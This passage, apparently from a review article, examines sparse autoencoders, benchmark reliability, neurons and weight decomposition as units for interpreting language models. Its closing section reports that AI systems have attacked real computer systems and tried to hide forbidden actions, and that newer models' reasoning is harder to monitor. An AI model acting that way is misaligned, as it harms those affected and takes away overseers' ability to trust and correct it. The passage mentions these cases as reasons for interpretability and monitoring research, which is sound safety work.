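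The version that stays near its random start also has more freedom than its name suggests. A decoder column with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction $r$ can be written as $0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$, where $u$ is any unit vector at right angles to $r$. Training determines $u$, so the column can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a direction that the model uses, compared with about 0.02 typically for two random directions in this space. The encoder is also trained, which probably explains why the labels of these features were almost as accurate as usual, at 0.88 compared with 0.90.

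However, the researchers also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which leaves at most 0.31 for the learned part. The editing score fell only to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637, so accurate feature directions matter less for these tests than people had assumed. In the editing test, an algorithm chooses which SAE features to change and can change many together, so a good score doesn't require any single feature to match a concept.

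### How reliable are the benchmarks?

When a benchmark gives two dictionaries similar scores, the dictionaries may be equally good or the benchmark may be too crude to separate them. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six of the tests in SAEBench, the most widely used collection. In one check, each test was run five times on the same SAE, changing only the test's random seed. If those five scores have standard deviation $s$, single runs on two SAEs have to differ by about $3.93\,s$ before we can be 95% confident that the SAEs differ.

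| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, five features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Label accuracy | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing, 5 datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Removing a misleading cue, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Damaging one class only, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found a probing gap of 0.029 between the trained SAE and the one with a random decoder. Chanin ran the same kind of test on another SAE for the same layer and found that single runs need a gap of at least 0.035 to show a difference. Part of the apparent match between trained and random dictionaries may therefore come from noise in the test.

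The tests in the last two rows of the table have a worse problem, which is that their scores can fall as an SAE trains for longer. This would imply that training makes the SAE worse. The cue-removal test automates the experiment with professors and nurses. The other test removes the features most closely tied to one class, such as a profession, and checks whether this degrades a probe for that class more than probes for other classes. Chanin found that scores fell on both tests when 500 features were removed, and on the cue-removal test in two of the four SAEs when only 10 were removed. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests to evaluate SAEs.

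Most research on SAE design compares small variations, so Chanin also trained four similar variants with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the others, a different variant scored best with each seed. The average correlation between rankings by different measures was 0.44 for very different SAEs and 0.08 for similar ones. A better score on one run of one of these tests is therefore weak evidence that a new SAE design finds features closer to the model's own.

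### Data with planted features

A repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, researchers need data for which they know the true features.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) builds artificial activations from 16,384 features in a 768-dimensional space. About two-thirds of the features belong to trees in which a child can fire only if its parent does, and siblings never fire together. Some features are common but most are rare, and about 34 are active at once. The SAEs have only 4,096 features, because a language model presumably has more concepts than any SAE can represent.

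The F1 score measured how well each SAE feature detects the planted feature it matches best. It is high only if a detector has few false alarms and few misses. The best SAE design reached about 0.88, while linear probes trained with the correct answers reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. So a linear method could extract the information, but the SAEs didn't fully separate it. Every concept in this data is a straight direction by construction, so the SAEs' failure can't be due to concepts that aren't straight directions, which is how people often explain SAE failures.

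The Matryoshka SAE recovered the planted features best, despite relatively poor reconstruction. It has to reconstruct the activations several times, using progressively larger parts of its dictionary, which encourages it to keep broad features. Matching pursuit, which picks features one at a time and subtracts each before choosing the next, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. When the researchers squeezed the same features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit explained more of the variation but matched fewer of the true features. This gives some support to Bricken and colleagues' choice of a simple encoder.

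Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, reports a more complete failure. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, with four to eight active on average. In some settings, half or all of the features belonged to nested pairs like "animal" and "dog". Theory predicts that the best possible dictionary merges such pairs. Plascencia trained 200 SAEs in ten settings, and none recovered all the features or merged a pair. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but at most 3.6% of the true features had a close match in any setting. Training for twice as long in one setting made almost no difference. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with a more usual procedure, also never recovered all the features or merged a pair.

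The likely reason is that these SAEs were not very sparse. In the settings with 256 learned features, 75 to 123 were active on an average input, counting those that were barely on. The space has only 64 dimensions, so an SAE with that many active features can reconstruct nearly any point without finding the true features. SAEs used on language models have a much smaller share of active features, so the recovery rate probably doesn't carry over to them. Still, Plascencia shows that a trained SAE can end up far from the best solution to its own loss. We should therefore be careful about using Dorrell's constraints, which describe optimal dictionaries, to predict what a particular SAE will do.

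### Does success on planted data carry over?

Several patterns in SynthSAEBench also appear in real models. Matryoshka SAEs do well at probing despite weaker reconstruction, ordinary probes beat SAE features, and a higher L0 leads to fewer misses but more false alarms. The prediction that a low L0 spoils features also came from artificial data, and results from Gemma and Llama give it some support.

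In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the Top-k design's success on synthetic data did not carry over to real activations. Top-k recovered 99.9% of planted features when all of them were equally common, while three other designs recovered almost none. When some features were much rarer than others, as they are in real models, Top-k's recovery rate fell to 43%. On real activations, neither Top-k SAEs nor the other designs had a clear advantage over versions with random parts.

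The ranking of designs can change even on the same artificial data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, of four designs run on SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs matched the planted features worst, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found them best. The two teams used different training settings and somewhat different measures, so both results may be right. But choosing a design for a language model from either ranking alone would be risky.

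Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE that fails when all its assumptions hold is unlikely to work on a real model. This is reasonable but not proven, because the planted directions are random, while a trained model might arrange its concepts in ways that make them easier to separate. Success on planted directions is harder to interpret, because nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they depend on each other, or how many of them are curved.

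### A known answer inside a real model

For a narrow enough task, researchers can build a reference dictionary for a real model. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) builds one for sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2-small completes with "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model detects which name occurs twice and where, then copies the other one.

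Makelov, Lange and Nanda described each sentence by three properties: the name that occurs once, the name that occurs twice, and which comes first. They used these labels to compute a dictionary with a direction for each value of each property. This supervised dictionary reconstructed the activations well enough for the model to do the task, and changing its entries changed the model's answers as intended. So these properties describe well what the activations contain for this task.

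They then compared SAEs with it. Requiring the SAE to have a feature for "the first name is Mary", say, would be unfair, because it might divide up the same information differently. So in the editing test, an algorithm could remove and add any of the SAE's features to turn one sentence's activation into another's, without using the features' labels. They judged the SAE by how few features the algorithm had to change and whether the model then behaved as it should.

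The SAEs contained interpretable features for the task but gave less control than the supervised dictionary. SAEs trained only on sentences of this kind needed fewer changes than those trained on general text. Makelov later reported that SAEs can match supervised features for steering on this task, so the gap may depend on the SAE.

Makelov and colleagues also found two distortions that would have been hard to recognise without a reference. When an activation contained two relevant concepts, an SAE often learned only the one with the larger magnitude, even if the difference was slight. An SAE could also split a property with two values, such as which name comes first, into many features with no clear meaning. Both distortions also appeared in small artificial examples, which suggests that they come from SAE training rather than from something peculiar to GPT-2.

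Someone with only the SAE might have concluded that the model ignores the weaker concept, or that it distinguishes many kinds of word order. The supervised dictionary rules out both conclusions, but researchers could build it only because they already knew which properties mattered. For a feature that nobody expected, they can still repeat the training on a random model, vary L0, and test whether the feature affects the original model as its label predicts.

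## Are neurons or weight components better units than learned features?

Another way to test a learned feature is to see whether quite different units explain the same behaviour. If those units pass the same experiments, the experiments can't show that the model uses the feature.

Suppose a layer adds (3, 4) to the residual stream whenever a text is about Texas. A dictionary might describe this as one feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and activation 5. The layer might use two neurons, one adding (3, 0) and the other (0, 4). Switching off the feature would have the same effect as switching off both neurons. To tell the two descriptions apart, researchers need a case where the neurons act separately, such as a text on which only one fires.

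Neurons and CLT features also gave similar results for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer through CLT features, while Arora and colleagues traced Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's answer to a similar question through neurons. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high attribution scores, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". The groups match those in Claude's graph. Changing the strength of any group except "state" changed Llama's top answer. When the team suppressed the "Texas" group, Llama still named a state capital, but for a different state.

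Together, the two studies are good evidence that language models can answer this question by first working out the state. But CLT features and neurons both passed the same kind of test, so the results give no reason to prefer either as the model's own units.

### The renewed case for neurons

Neurons are already part of the model, so using them requires no extra training and leaves no reconstruction error. Researchers moved away from them because most seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Goodfire, October 2026) argues that this was a mistake. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job and 7% have two related jobs, while 2–4% are not yet understood.

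A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In many recent language models, a neuron multiplies two measurements of the residual stream $h$:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot h)\,(u \cdot h)$$

The neuron then adds $a\,w$ to the stream. The vectors $g$, $u$ and $w$ are fixed after training. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, so the first factor acts as a gate that is close to zero when $g \cdot h$ is well below zero. The second factor can be positive or negative. If $g \cdot h$ is 2 and $u \cdot h$ is −3, the activation is about 1.76 × −3 = −5.3, and the neuron pushes the stream in the direction opposite to $w$. A single neuron can therefore have two different functions, one for each sign of its activation, and Cammarata counts them separately.

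Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows offshoots during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The essay also re-examines InceptionV1, an older image model that supplied some of the best-known polysemantic neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been interpretable, but 99–100% were in a version with newer architectural improvements and the same size and training data.

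Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single job. How one counts jobs matters a lot for offshoots. Someone who watched the "iy" neuron grow would see one job that expanded, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might count two. Three years earlier, Bricken and colleagues rated the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. The models and tools have improved, but some of the difference between that result and 90% must come from a change in what counts as interpretable.

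A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

The team then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the neuron's activations by role. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. A judge model given only a description could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. The descriptions could also be used to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a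 sample of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure comes from a fairly easy test, because the passages that did not activate the neuron were random text. The wrong label "the sum ends in 5" might also have passed such a test. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values a model guessed from the description. The guessed values undid 73% of the reversible damage from switching the neuron off. So the descriptions contain a good deal of information about how strongly a neuron fires, at least in the range where it matters most.

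### What a neuron contributes

Neurons look more coherent when researchers study what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as which texts activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases, but an automated description of the texts that activate it doesn't mention John.

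A list of activating texts would make this neuron look polysemantic, but it makes the same contribution each time because a neuron always writes along the same vector $w$, whatever made it fire. The vector could still combine several concepts, so Shone and Dunlap checked how often a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once. They found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

To read these contributions, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It measures how small changes at one layer affect the model's later activity, averages this over many token positions, and uses the average to translate a vector into words. Anthropic reports that some positions have very noisy gradients that corrupt the average, and that an improved version, the J++ lens, reveals intermediate reasoning steps more reliably. The 1% figure therefore depends partly on what the lens can detect. It counts occasions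 on which a neuron adds two concepts together, not neurons that serve different purposes on different occasions, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have a single meaning.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represented related concepts.

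So a neuron can be interpretable and still be too small a unit to explain a behaviour. Goodfire similarly found that some neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B specialise in whether a number is odd or even, and others in its remainder after division by five. Clusters of these neurons together perform addition, and the same neurons help the model calculate with days and months.

Individual interpretable neurons may still be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods. SAE features did worse in AxBench, but the two studies used different tasks and models.

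### Do the comparisons measure the same thing?

In 2025, *Circuit Tracing* reached the opposite conclusion about neurons. Ameisen and colleagues compared per-layer and cross-layer transcoders with the model's own neurons, treating any neuron below an activation threshold as off. Both kinds of transcoder clearly beat the neurons on interpretability and reconstruction. The 2026 studies don't directly contradict this, because they use neurons differently and judge them by different standards.

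A neuron can fire strongly without affecting the prediction under study, so its activation doesn't reliably show whether it belongs in a circuit. Arora and colleagues instead chose neurons by their estimated effect on the output, and were able to account for subject-verb agreement with about 200 neurons. They point out that Ameisen and colleagues never tried neurons in their tracing method. Keeping only neurons above a threshold also discards the combined contribution of the weaker ones. When *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* corrected for this loss, neurons preserved a model's predictions better than transcoders did.

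The standards for interpretability differ too. The "John" neuron would do badly if a judge saw only the texts that activate it, but well if the judge saw what it writes. Features can also look better when people examine their effects, as the two "green" features did. A fair comparison would judge both neurons and features by what activates them and by what they affect, with equally good descriptions.

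"Sparse" has several meanings as well. Two hundred neurons may be enough to choose between "is" and "are", but a model needs many more to predict ordinary text. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9%, the figure from Tigges and colleagues. These are the results for the four families of ordinary models, without experts:

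| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rises about twentyfold, and explaining everything the model does on one token would mean examining far more neurons.

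The 92.2% figure also excludes Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which is always on, unlike the experts that the router chooses. Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. inneratom-ai calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons when the shared expert is included, rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

By comparison, the largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku used only 235 features per token. But its reconstruction error gives little reason to think that loss would rise by no more than 2.9% if it replaced every MLP layer. Using fewer units isn't clearly better if they leave out much more of the computation.

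The results may also depend on the network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image model from 2012, neurons gave less complete and less interpretable explanations than principal components. Cammarata could reply that older architectures produce messier neurons. That may be right, but then neurons would be good units only in some architectures, and researchers would have to check each new one.

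### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

A third kind of unit comes from the model's weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* introduces adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which splits each weight matrix into simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each piece, or subcomponent, measures its input along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. These vectors resemble a feature's encoder row and decoder column, but the subcomponents have no nonlinearity of their own. The subcomponents and the remainder $\Delta$ sum exactly to the original matrix, and the model's own nonlinearities stay in place. The method therefore can't, unlike a transcoder, replace an MLP layer with a different kind of network.

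However, many sets of pieces add up to the same matrix, so training needs a further criterion to select among them. For example, a matrix that copies a point in a plane could be split into one piece that copies the horizontal coordinate and one that copies the vertical, or into two pieces that each copy along one diagonal.

It does so by looking for a solution in which the model needs few subcomponents on any one token. A second network assigns each subcomponent a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for every token. The method then weakens the subcomponents by multiplying each one by a number $m_c$:

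$$W' = \sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^\top + m_\Delta\,\Delta, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

A subcomponent with importance 1 has to stay fully on, while one with importance 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1, as can the remainder. If the importances are right, any choice of strengths within these limits should barely change the model's output.

This is stricter than removing all the unimportant subcomponents together. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to the score of a word and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both would seem unnecessary in a test that removed them together. Removing only one changes the score by 5, so VPD has to mark both as important.

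The training loss has five terms:

$$L = \beta_1 L_{adv} + \beta_2 L_{rand} + \beta_3 L_{imp} + \beta_4 L_{freq} + \beta_5 L_\Delta$$

The first two terms measure how much the output probabilities change when the method weakens subcomponents. For $L_{rand}$ it picks the strengths at random, and for $L_{adv}$ it searches for the combination that changes the probabilities most. The third term keeps the importances low. The fourth adds a penalty for subcomponents that are important on many tokens, which discourages the method from combining two unrelated functions in one subcomponent. The last keeps the remainder small.

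The team applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents were in use, and an average of 205 had an importance above zero on each token. The table shows the model's loss under different conditions, all without the remainder. The last column shows how much of its training compute the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

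| Subcomponents | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 2.71 | 100% |
| All fully on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above zero | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The subcomponents that the method labels unimportant evidently matter together, since removing all of them reduces the model's performance to its level about an eighth of the way through training. Carefully chosen combinations do much more harm. After 20 steps of searching for the worst combination, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25, at which point the output bore little relation to the original. The team would like more robustness, but doesn't think a good decomposition has to withstand every attack, because a strong enough search can exploit interference between parts that normally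 play almost no role.

### How the weight components compare

VPD's clearest advantage over transcoders is that it doesn't seem to split features. When the team varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by this test's count, while the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size. VPD discourages splitting one subcomponent into many specialised copies, because copies judged unimportant on a token may still be partly on and would distort the output. The stable count is encouraging, but it doesn't by itself show that every run finds the same subcomponents.

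The other comparisons are closer. With each method's usual training, VPD did less damage to the model's predictions than transcoders for the same number of active units. But VPD, unlike ordinary transcoders, is trained on the model's final output. With matched training objectives, VPD's overall lead disappeared, although it still did better when the test differed from the training objective. In an automated test, VPD's subcomponents were about as coherent as ordinary transcoder features once the team ignored importances below 0.1.

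VPD can also split attention layers, which standard attribution graphs treat as fixed. In the second layer of the small model, several heads attend mainly to recent tokens. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both spread over several heads, seem to cause this. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing others had little effect. A catalogue of heads would list this behaviour several times.

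The most useful result for circuit tracing comes from the prompt "The princess lost", after which the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The team first looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that could produce "her" with all the others turned off. Six were enough, and they form two paths. One carries information about being female from "princess", and the other detects the verb "lost" and promotes pronouns. With only these six active, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

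The six subcomponents score better than the original model, which suggests that they leave out parts of the model that favour other words. When the team set the remaining subcomponents to the most damaging strengths it could find, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A graph trained to withstand such changes needed 150 subcomponents, and even then the probability fell to 0.443 in the worst case. The adversarial test is severe, so some of the 150 may matter only under unusual interventions. But the example shows that a small, readable circuit can produce an answer without fully explaining how the model produces it. Any search for the smallest sufficient circuit can have this problem, whether its units are features, neurons or pieces of weights.

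The team also used a subcomponent to edit the model. They found one that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and changed the direction it writes so that the model would finish each emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, as expected from the subcomponent's role. However, LoRA fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. The team had also chosen this behaviour because few subcomponents seemed to control it.

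These units are still products of a training method. The team isn't confident that its measures of simplicity are the best ones, and a different penalty might divide the same weights differently. The graphs between subcomponents also rely on gradients, so they have some of the same limits as the SAE feature circuits that Marks and colleagues built. It is also unclear how well the method would work on a model hundreds of times larger.

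### What the laboratories have decided

While researchers were comparing these units, two of the laboratories that had done most to develop SAEs and transcoders stopped making a full decomposition their main aim. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that over the previous year it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Some months before the announcement, its SAE features had done worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful intent. The team now tries to solve problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well, chooses those where its skills give it an advantage, and measures its progress with empirical feedback.

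Anthropic described a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had historically focused mainly on understanding models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now gives more weight to work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying models at other levels of abstraction.

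One reason is that developers need to understand misaligned behaviour as it appears in training and use. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Another reason is that written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what a model is "thinking". Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

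These are reasons to work on something more urgent, and they leave open whether models have a feature basis. But they change what we need units for. Lindsey wants better monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Such a monitor has to catch bad behaviour reliably, and a probe or a handful of neurons might do that without a complete list of the model's parts.
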